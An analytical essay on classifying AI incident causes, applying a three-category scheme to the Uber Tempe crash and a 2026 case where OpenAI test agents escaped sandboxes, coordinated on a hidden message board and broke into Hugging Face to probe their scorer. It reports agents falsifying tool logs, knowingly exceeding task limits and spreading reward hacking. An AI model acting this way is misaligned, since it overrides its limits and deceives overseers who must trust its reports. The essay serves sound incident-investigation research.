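Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied in a letter that three of the studies they counted as reliable had good average agreement because of codes that clearly didn't apply. By Burnham's count, five of the six studies that had examined agreement between raters found HFACS unreliable. Burnham added that the Air Force had stopped coding two classes of ground accident in 2015 because the Defense Department's version, DOD-HFACS, was unreliable.

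Shappell answered that the detailed codes aren't part of HFACS, and that the Air Force should have cut the codes instead of abandoning the framework. Shappell also attributed some poor results to a lack of training and to tasks in which coders had to identify the causes before classifying them. The point about the codes is fair, because choosing among 147 codes is much harder than choosing among 19 categories. But investigators of a new accident always have to identify the causes first, so poor results on those tasks count against HFACS in practice.

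Experts don't always agree on how to classify causes either. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a test in military air traffic control in which both controllers and human factors specialists showed low consensus about the categories.

Results from surgery are more encouraging. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* describes a method for classifying non-technical errors in cases where a patient died. After refining the method, researchers tested it on 430 new cases, which is a fairer check than reusing the old ones. Kappa for agreement across all four domains rose from 0.64 to 0.69. It was 0.85 for decision-making alone, so decision errors aren't always hard to classify. But agreement on situational awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on, fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

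### The three-category scheme itself

Ezell and colleagues report no test of agreement on their scheme, and nobody else appears to have published one. The HFACS results suggest that analysts would agree more often on the three categories than on the four cognitive functions, and least often on the sub-types. Decision-making has the most sub-types in the scheme, and decision errors were the hardest category in Ergai's test.

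The three categories might still be harder to apply consistently than the four levels of HFACS. HFACS can separate a pilot's errors from a supervisor's because they are different people, but the line between system and contextual factors can blur, and Ezell and colleagues let analysts choose between them based on the remedy. A fixed rule based on what stays the same across uses would probably improve agreement. Unlike investigators of pilot error, investigators of AI agents can sometimes settle a disagreement by running the agent again, if they have a complete log and access to the system.

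In a convincing test, several analysts would both find and classify the causes of about 100 incidents, using the full records. They could record more than one category for each incident. The researchers would publish the raw counts and a separate kappa for each category and function, all based on classifications made before any discussion, and then try any revised definitions on new incidents. Without such a test, if one developer reports more cognitive errors than another, the difference could come from the analysts instead of the agents.

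## Two investigations sorted by the three categories

Few AI incidents have public records detailed enough to test a scheme of causes, but the two discussed here do. In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the investigators used Ezell and colleagues' categories, so sorting their findings is only an exercise in applying the scheme, and another analyst might sort some of them differently.

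### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent new ones and does not assign blame. The main source on the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. It was repeating a test route at night, on a dry road with street lighting, at 45 miles an hour. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

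| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Tracks her, also labels her an unknown object and a bicyclist, and does not predict her path correctly | Still looking down |
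| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 second | | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene. The sensors first detected her when the car was roughly 100 metres away, at least three times the distance it needed to stop with hard braking.

Three design choices help to explain why the car didn't stop. The first is that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB finding quoted in Fortune (2019). The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. That matters because a vehicle will probably continue along its lane, while a person on foot may be crossing it.

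Uber had also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and the design relied on the operator in those cases. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 7 metres per second each second, so if the brakes had acted at once, 1.2 seconds of braking could have roughly halved the impact speed.

Uber turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests, without fully replacing them. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection.

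### The operator, the road, the company and the state

The NTSB gave the "probable cause" as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

The NTSB then named five contributing factors. Three were failures by Uber: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice the phone.

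The fourth factor was the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. The fifth was Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. The state had no safety-focused process for approving tests, and still had none when the NTSB published its report.

The road isn't on the list, although the NTSB describes it in detail. The central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs beside it prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

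Uber changed its practices at several levels too. It put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's safety systems available again. It also told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In the technical report it published in August 2026, OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

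- **May.** During training, agents that couldn't get the files they needed began to leave notes for one another on a server that supplied software packages. Some agents also reached the internet, and an internal team noticed.
- **26 and 27 June.** Agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't have to stop.
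- **4 to 7 July.** The agents' activity overloaded the server. Responders discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they had found. The tests then resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the agents' messages were.
- **8 to 13 July.** Agents created a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into parts of Hugging Face. They obtained credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.
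- **16 to 21 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, and it told the public a day later.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the central days of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is available to OpenAI's customers.

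### The causes that OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47).

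Agents rarely gave up. The longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to join the board. Some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's customers get.

OpenAI also searched its training records for the origins of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took more control of its machine than anyone had intended, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. In rare cases, agents also learned to communicate through channels nobody had given them. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly flat in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

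After the incident, OpenAI compared how models behaved with and without the system prompt and scaffolding from its products. In preliminary experiments, including them could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Since the comparison changed only the agent's instructions and surrounding code, not the model, it suggests that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But their absence doesn't explain why the model tended to attack infrastructure.

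### Where the two reports differ

The reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were trying to find out how the scorer (the program that would grade them) worked. They used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 per cent as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly interested in solutions or records. The researchers didn't check these labels in detail. Many agents had both motives, so the reports differ partly in emphasis.

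However, the chronology supports Wijk and colleagues. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to get a correct answer to any task without solving it. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers would have passed.

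The attack therefore depended on a false belief, which would count as an error of understanding under the scheme. But correcting that belief would have been a poor remedy, because agents that knew the truth could have cheated at once and attracted much less attention.

The reports also give different impressions of the records. OpenAI says it saw attempts to falsify records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found about 96 transcripts, some 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had falsified a tool's recorded output. All were small tests, and OpenAI's statement may concern different records, because it appears in a discussion of training. Even so, the finding shows that an activity log can be wrong because of the agent under investigation, not only because of the company that keeps it.

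Agents were more candid in their reasoning traces than in their recorded tool use. They wrote about deceiving the scorer and showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Many also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back, and one refused to take part. The researchers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

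### What outsiders could see

Ezell and colleagues had suggested that developers give investigators on-site access after severe incidents. This investigation came close to that. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, questioned nine of its staff and received about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces.

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received a much larger set, which they checked against the message board and found to cover more than 90 per cent. They did not discover that agents had falsified tool records until they had this larger set.

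There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They warn that they might not have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI had also deactivated the internal model, so they couldn't repeat the incident with one condition changed.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. It withheld the size of the agents' budgets and details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the reasoning traces. Some readers argued that such a report should not be called independent. Wijk and colleagues reply that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and they published several findings that embarrass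 the company.

The limits on what the researchers could ask seem more serious than the redactions. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. A month earlier, The Decoder reported that METR had called for investigations into the "motives" that drive such behaviour and how training and deployment produce them. The researchers could study the motives, but the evidence about training comes only from OpenAI.

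The exact prompt is also missing. OpenAI did not publish it and did not answer a question about changes to prompts (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness. That makes a misunderstanding of the task unlikely, but outsiders can't check the wording.

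Both reports leave some causes unexplained. OpenAI says its on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test didn't have to stop, but gives no reason for the advice. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why many agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. They suspect an outside process ended the runs, and don't know whether the agents would otherwise have achieved their goal.

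### The dispute over blame

Forlini's headline calls the intrusion a "rogue AI attack". Some critics object to this kind of language because it hides human decisions. People at OpenAI decided to train a model for persistence, gave it tasks that might be impossible, let it work for days and switched off the usual filters. They didn't stop the test on 27 June, and they resumed testing on 7 July after finding that agents had taken over a server.

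The word "rogue" also suggests that an obedient system suddenly changed, but OpenAI's records show that the behaviour grew during training. The confluence that OpenAI described as rare may be rare across all of the company's work, but unsolved tasks made up a fifth of this test, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

An account that mentioned only human decisions would also be incomplete. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, their instructions ruled out other methods, and many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If investigators treated the incident as an ordinary security lapse, they would see stronger barriers as a sufficient response.

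These two accounts are compatible, because blaming the agents' choices doesn't rule out holding others responsible. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, an investigator who records a cognitive error should trace it back to the people who built and ran the agent. But a database may show only one label, and that label suggests who should act.

| What an analyst records about the intrusion | Category | Who seems responsible |
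|---|---|---|
| Agents put a passing score above the limits of their task | Cognitive error | The agents |
| Training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles | System factor | The people who trained the model |
| Agents had impossible tasks and very large budgets | Contextual factor | The people who designed and ran the test |
| Staff let the test continue after an alert | None | Incident responders and their managers |

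Analysts can likewise classify the Tempe crash in different ways, depending on how they describe it. They could record that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk, a contextual factor that directs attention to the victim, or that the software made no allowance for people who do, a system factor that directs attention to Uber. Both statements describe the same mismatch between the car and the road, but an analyst who recorded only the first would miss the part that Uber could fix.

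The order of the findings also matters. A reader who stopped at the NTSB's probable cause would learn that the operator was distracted, but not that the company had left her alone with a machine it expected to fail sometimes. The pilots' federation IFALPA opposed a separate paragraph on causes for this reason.

### Which findings fit

The table sorts the main findings by how well the scheme accommodates them.

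| | Tempe | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one category | System: no allowance for jaywalkers; no emergency braking to soften a crash. Contextual: the pedestrian's crossing; the brick pattern | System: training that rewarded probing. Contextual: impossible tasks; large budgets. Cognitive: the false belief about the scorer |
| Fit several or fit poorly | The changing labels; the disabled Volvo systems; the distracted operator | The missing safeguards; messages from other agents; knowingly exceeding the task |
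| Fit none | Uber's risk assessment, oversight of operators and measures against complacency; Arizona's lack of an approval process | The decisions not to stop the test and to resume it; the week before OpenAI noticed the attack |

The findings in the first row are the most useful to engineers, and they show that the scheme can work for a car as well as for a language model. In Tempe, the four functions help locate the software's error. It succeeded at observation, because it detected the pedestrian in time, but failed at understanding, because it didn't work out what she was or where she was going. Better sensors would therefore probably not have saved her. When the software failed to brake at 1.2 seconds, it was following a rule that Uber had chosen, so this was not a further cognitive error.

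Budgets are a contextual factor. In the ExploitGym tests, a generous budget contributed to the problem, whereas Ezell and colleagues warn that an agent may have too little time or computing power for its task.

The changing labels in the second row are an error of understanding and also the visible result of a system factor, a design that did not account for jaywalkers. An analyst should record both the error and the system factor, since both are part of the causal chain.

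Whether the disabled safeguards were a system factor or a contextual one depends on what counts as the same system. A system factor stays the same in every use. If the agent is the model together with its prompt and scaffolding, the test used a different agent from the one in OpenAI's products, and its lack of safeguards was a system factor. If the agent is just the model, the safeguards varied between uses, so their absence was contextual. The same question applies to the Volvo's braking, which was off in every test but available in ordinary driving. Analysts could settle such cases by naming the exact version and configuration before classifying anything.

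Messages between agents are harder to classify because each one is a contextual factor for the agent that reads it, much like a web page with bad advice, and an action, perhaps an error, by the agent that wrote it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. That suggests strong mutual influence, although most had come to the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. Because the scheme leaves out teamwork, applying its three categories to one agent at a time would produce hundreds of similar records that don't show how the group divided its work.

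An AI system knowingly exceeding its task counts as a decision-making error, just as an honest mistake would. Investigators could tell the two apart only by separately recording conflicts with instructions.

The operator's distraction fits the categories worst, although the NTSB considered it the probable cause. The cognitive errors category covers only errors by the AI system, so it excludes hers. Her inattention was a condition of that trip, which makes it contextual in the broad sense, but it isn't part of the task, the tools or the information. Any scheme for AI systems that work under human supervision needs to account for the supervisor.

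The last row confirms the gap at the organisational level that CAST is designed to fill, and shows how large it can be. The NTSB's statement of cause lists the operator's distraction and five contributing factors. Of these six parts, only the pedestrian's crossing clearly fits one of the three categories. The operator's distraction fits poorly, and the other four, which concern Uber and Arizona, fit none. An analyst could trace some of Uber's design choices back to its poor risk assessment, but not its failure to watch its operators.

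All three parts of OpenAI's "confluence" fit the three categories, mainly because OpenAI was explaining the behaviour of its agents, which is what the scheme was made for. The impossible tasks and the messages were contextual factors, and the persistence came from both training and generous budgets. OpenAI's list leaves out the people who kept the test running. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI acknowledges that early signs could have led to a faster response, and says that it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Its planned changes include rules on who can stop a test, and staff must now pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A database with only the three categories would have no entry for the causes that these changes address.

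## Why learning systems are hard to fit into causal categories

Several findings from Tempe and Hugging Face fitted no category because the scheme leaves out organisations, and a fourth category would cover them. Some other problems come from the way AI agents learn, and extra categories would not solve them. Developers train most of an agent's behaviour into it instead of programming it explicitly. That behaviour can differ from one run to the next, and it can change when the agent interacts with other agents.

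### No complete specification

An investigator who finds a stuck valve can compare it with the design and conclude that it failed. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that investigators cannot make this comparison for language models. A system fails only if it does not meet a requirement, and nobody has set out everything that a language model must and must not do, or where people can safely use it.

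Harmful behaviour may therefore be what the system learned in training. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, probably scored highly in training, so it is hard to say what broke down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says of AI accidents in general that a system can do its task well and still cause something its designers wanted to avoid. It recommends tracing each failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or an interaction between them, without assuming that the objective was wrong.

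The lack of a specification is partly the developers' own doing. According to Kroll and colleagues, many of them gave up requirements engineering, the practice of working out and recording what software has to do, because they assumed that machine learning was an entirely new kind of software. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the practice to machine learning, starting from a standard formula:

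*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* is what engineers assume about the surroundings, *S* is what the machine must do, and *R* is what people want to be true as a result. The formula means that if *D* and *S* hold, *R* must hold.

In a simplified version of the Tempe crash, *R* is that the car doesn't hit pedestrians, and *S* is that it recognises pedestrians at crosswalks and brakes for them. *R* follows from *S* only if *D* includes the assumption that nobody crosses anywhere else. Because that assumption was false, a car could have met *S* and still killed someone. An engineer can write down all three parts without describing the inside of a neural network, and an investigator can later ask which part was wrong.

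Carmakers already have a standard, ISO 21448, that covers unreasonable risks that arise even if nothing has failed, because a function isn't good enough for its purpose or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*, 2026).

Developers of language models have also begun to publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 short conversations that cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, so a model that complies writes one. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. Compliance ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking.

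The conference paper *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harsher test, in which an AI auditor pressures models over several turns. The test uses about 200 testable rules drawn from each of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. The violation rate fell from 11.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, and from 15.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

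Such documents give investigators an incomplete baseline. Guo and Wolfe's conversations don't yet cover agents carrying out tasks, and irreversible actions by agents are among the failures that persisted in the harsher test. OpenAI also keeps revising the Model Spec, so an investigator has to find out which version applied at the time of the incident.

The rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. In a random sample of requests, 1.1 per cent led all five of the OpenAI models tested to violate the Model Spec. The figure was 5.1 per cent for requests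 on which the five models disagreed strongly with one another. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may allow no acceptable answer, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictions and ambiguities in such cases.

Three language models, each given the full Model Spec, judged compliance with it. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 (in a version for more than two raters). A published specification lets an investigator replace "the agent failed" with "the agent broke this rule", which is easier to check, but some cases will remain a matter of interpretation.

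### Causes inside the model

An agent that breaks a rule may have given the rule too little weight or given something else too much, and the output can look the same either way. Reasoning traces can be inaccurate, so some researchers look for the cause in the model's internal activity.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on failures in four standard tests, which covered following instructions, mathematics, programming and long tasks for agents. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and for an alternative that would have put it right. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method explains the gap

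Δℓ = (score of the wrong token) − (score of the right token)

by working backwards through the model and giving each token of the input a share of it. Tokens with a positive share pushed the model towards the mistake, and tokens with a negative share pushed it away.

In one case, a user asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the request had not made the comma less likely, although it clearly did in a larger model from the same family.

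In three of the four tests, Tan and colleagues used the shares to find a likely cause for most of the failures they could analyse. The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. In a check on 60 failures, hiding the highest-ranked tokens (1.7 on average) made the model abandon its wrong choice every time.

Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, the analysis didn't show why a model calculating 1.0175²⁰ wrote 1.40 instead of about 1.41. Tan and colleagues think such errors need a finer analysis, at the level of individual neurons.

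The analysis covered only a minority of failures. Depending on the test, 17 to 41 per cent had a clear wrong token and a replacement that corrected the answer. The share was lowest for the agent tasks, which are the closest to real incidents. The method explains one choice at a time, so it is poorly suited to errors that build up over many steps. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

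The internal evidence didn't fall into natural categories either. Tan and colleagues took 23 failures that the input shares had not explained and grouped them twice, first by how the preference for the wrong token built up inside the model and then by where that preference came from. The two groupings matched no better than chance.

This analysis could still help make a distinction that often can't be made from behaviour alone. The missed instruction about commas looks like an error of observation, and the shares support that label because the instruction had little influence. However, an investigator needs access to the model's internals to calculate the shares.

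OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use a related method in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret more easily. In earlier work, the team compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave, and picked out the features that changed most. A comparison like this could connect an agent's error to the system factor behind it, if the developer has kept the older version.

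### Behaviour that varies between runs

Investigators who can't find a cause inside the model can re-run the incident with one condition changed. This is harder when the same input sometimes leads to success and sometimes to failure. *The Postmortem With No Root Cause* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post for software engineers, proposes explaining the failure rate instead of the single failure. In its example, an honest investigator would report that a change had cut wrongful approvals from about 4 per cent of ambiguous cases to 0.3 per cent, rather than that someone had fixed the bug.

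Rare failures take many runs to reproduce. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of runs, an investigator needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05. A behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs requires 2,995 runs.

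Seeing the behaviour once doesn't identify its cause. Suppose an investigator suspects that a badly worded request raised the failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent. They would need about 2,300 runs with the original wording and 2,300 with a better one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Running that many tests is practical for a chatbot's answer but not for an agent that works for days.

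An exact replay, using the version and settings that Ezell and colleagues want developers to record, can avoid some of this expense, but it shows only what happened in one run. To learn whether the failure was a fluke or tends to recur, the investigator still has to rerun the system with different random seeds.

A replay also requires the original model, and companies keep replacing their models. *Evaluation Blindness* uses the label "model drift" for cases in which a provider's update quietly changes how a model behaves. Under Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the update would be a system factor, but a customer whose prompts and code haven't changed may not know about it. A model may also behave differently when an investigator's replay looks like a test, so a replay without the failure is weak evidence that the agent was not at fault.

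Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to particular inputs. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part fails at random, but *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects this approach for software, whose faults come from its design. A language model's failures look random from run to run, yet their frequency depends heavily on its input. If the bill-paying agent mishandles 1 per cent of ordinary emails, that rate is weak evidence of how it will handle emails written by an attacker. Investigators can therefore use failure rates to compare two conditions of the same incident, but shouldn't treat a rate as a fixed property of the agent.

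### Errors that spread between agents

Re-running one agent alone can also remove the cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna, to find out how cheating spreads. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke this rule to pass the faulty test. In many of the experiments, agents could also open a record of code that their teammates had submitted, usually with a label of "accepted" or "rejected". These results come from several of the experiments:

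| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid separated several causes by changing one detail at a time. In teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. In another experiment, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

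The effect could carry over to a new task. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

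Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the figures don't show how often cheating spreads in real use.

All three of Ezell and colleagues' categories apply to these results, but the causes form a loop. An agent that copies a cheat makes a decision-making error, and its code then enters the record and becomes a contextual factor for the next agent. The rule that labels code "accepted" is part of the scaffolding, so it is a system factor. An investigator who tested one of these agents alone would usually see it follow the rules, and might mistakenly conclude that nothing was wrong with it.

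Vaid's method is also the best way to handle this difficulty. Investigators can treat the whole group of agents as the system, then change one message or label and see what happens. They would need complete activity logs from every agent.

Analysts can also record the boundary between components where a problem began. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 incidents in systems with several AI components this way. Of these, 38 fell under retrieving information, 31 under generating text, 29 under using tools and 28 under coordinating the components. If one agent passes the wrong file to another, an analyst could record the handover as the location without deciding which agent was at fault. This works less well when hundreds of agents read a shared record, because its influence doesn't cross any single boundary.

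### Categories that age

Any list of causes reflects the technology of its time. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI techniques from before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in that taxonomy. Ezell and colleagues expect their own list to become outdated in a similar way, and say that a better understanding of how agents work may require changes to the cognitive errors it includes in particular.

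New kinds of failure can appear quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from the failures it had seen.

Updating a list of causes makes it harder to compare one year with another. Suppose a database records 40 of 100 incidents as decision-making errors. The next year, its editors add a category for fabrication and use it for 15 incidents that they would previously have recorded as decision-making errors. The number of decision-making errors falls to 25, although the agents are no better at making decisions.

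Editors can correct for this by labelling a sample of the old incidents under both versions of the list. If 15 of the 40 old errors also move to the new category, the apparent improvement disappears. This works only if the old records are detailed enough to apply a distinction introduced after they were written, and companies may have deleted the logs.

Broad categories should last longer than narrow ones. Future agents will still have to take in information and act on it, so "observation" and "action execution" may well outlast "system prompt" and "scaffolding". But broad categories give an engineer less information. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether any list of categories can cover every incident without overlaps and still be specific enough to be informative.

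### The categories as prompts for hypotheses

Ezell and colleagues' general answer to these difficulties is to offer the categories as a way to generate hypotheses about an incident. They accept that the categories overlap and leave some causes out, and they judge a category by whether it helps an analyst find a remedy.

This defence is convincing for investigations of a single incident. For one of Vaid's cheating agents, the heading "system factors" would prompt an investigator to check how the scaffolding decides what to accept, "contextual factors" to check what the agent had read, and "cognitive errors" to ask whether the agent overlooked the rule or broke it knowingly. The investigator can test the first two ideas by changing the label or removing the cheat from the record. Those tests work the same way even if another analyst would have listed the label under a different heading.

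The other difficulties are also easier to manage in a single case. The investigator needs only a clear statement of what people wanted the agent to do on that occasion, not a complete specification of the agent. The investigator can still test an agent whose behavior varies between runs, but the tests take more runs.

Gaps in the list can still do harm, because people tend to look for what a list mentions. None of the three headings would lead an investigator to ask who decided that passing the visible tests was good enough. Adding prompts about the organisation and about other agents would reduce this risk, and under this defence they wouldn't have to fit neatly with the rest of the list.

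The defence doesn't work for counting causes across many incidents, because counts are only comparable if different analysts give similar cases the same label. Analysts often disagree, and choosing a category for its usefulness makes disagreement more likely. Sidhu and colleagues point out that analysis across incidents needs a common taxonomy, whereas the AI Incident Database hosts several because reasonable people may classify the same case differently.

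Assigning each incident a single cause makes labels more consistent but can make the totals arbitrary. When an incident had several contributing factors, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* counted the one that came first in the written summary. That rule is easy to apply, but it makes the totals depend partly on the order in which engineers describe events.

Even if the categories overlap, a database could list every factor that investigators found and report how often each appeared. Blank entries are a bigger problem, because an investigator who uses the categories as prompts may stop after finding a good remedy. A blank entry for training data could then mean that the training data played no part or that nobody checked. A database could separate the two by requiring investigators to mark every factor as "found", "ruled out" or "not examined". But they would then need fixed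 definitions and a complete list of factors, and according to the defence, the categories can do without both.

In the meantime, researchers can more safely count facts that a log shows directly, such as whether an agent had permission to delete files or could read other agents' work. These counts would show which conditions are common in incidents. To find out whether a condition makes incidents more likely, researchers would also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong.
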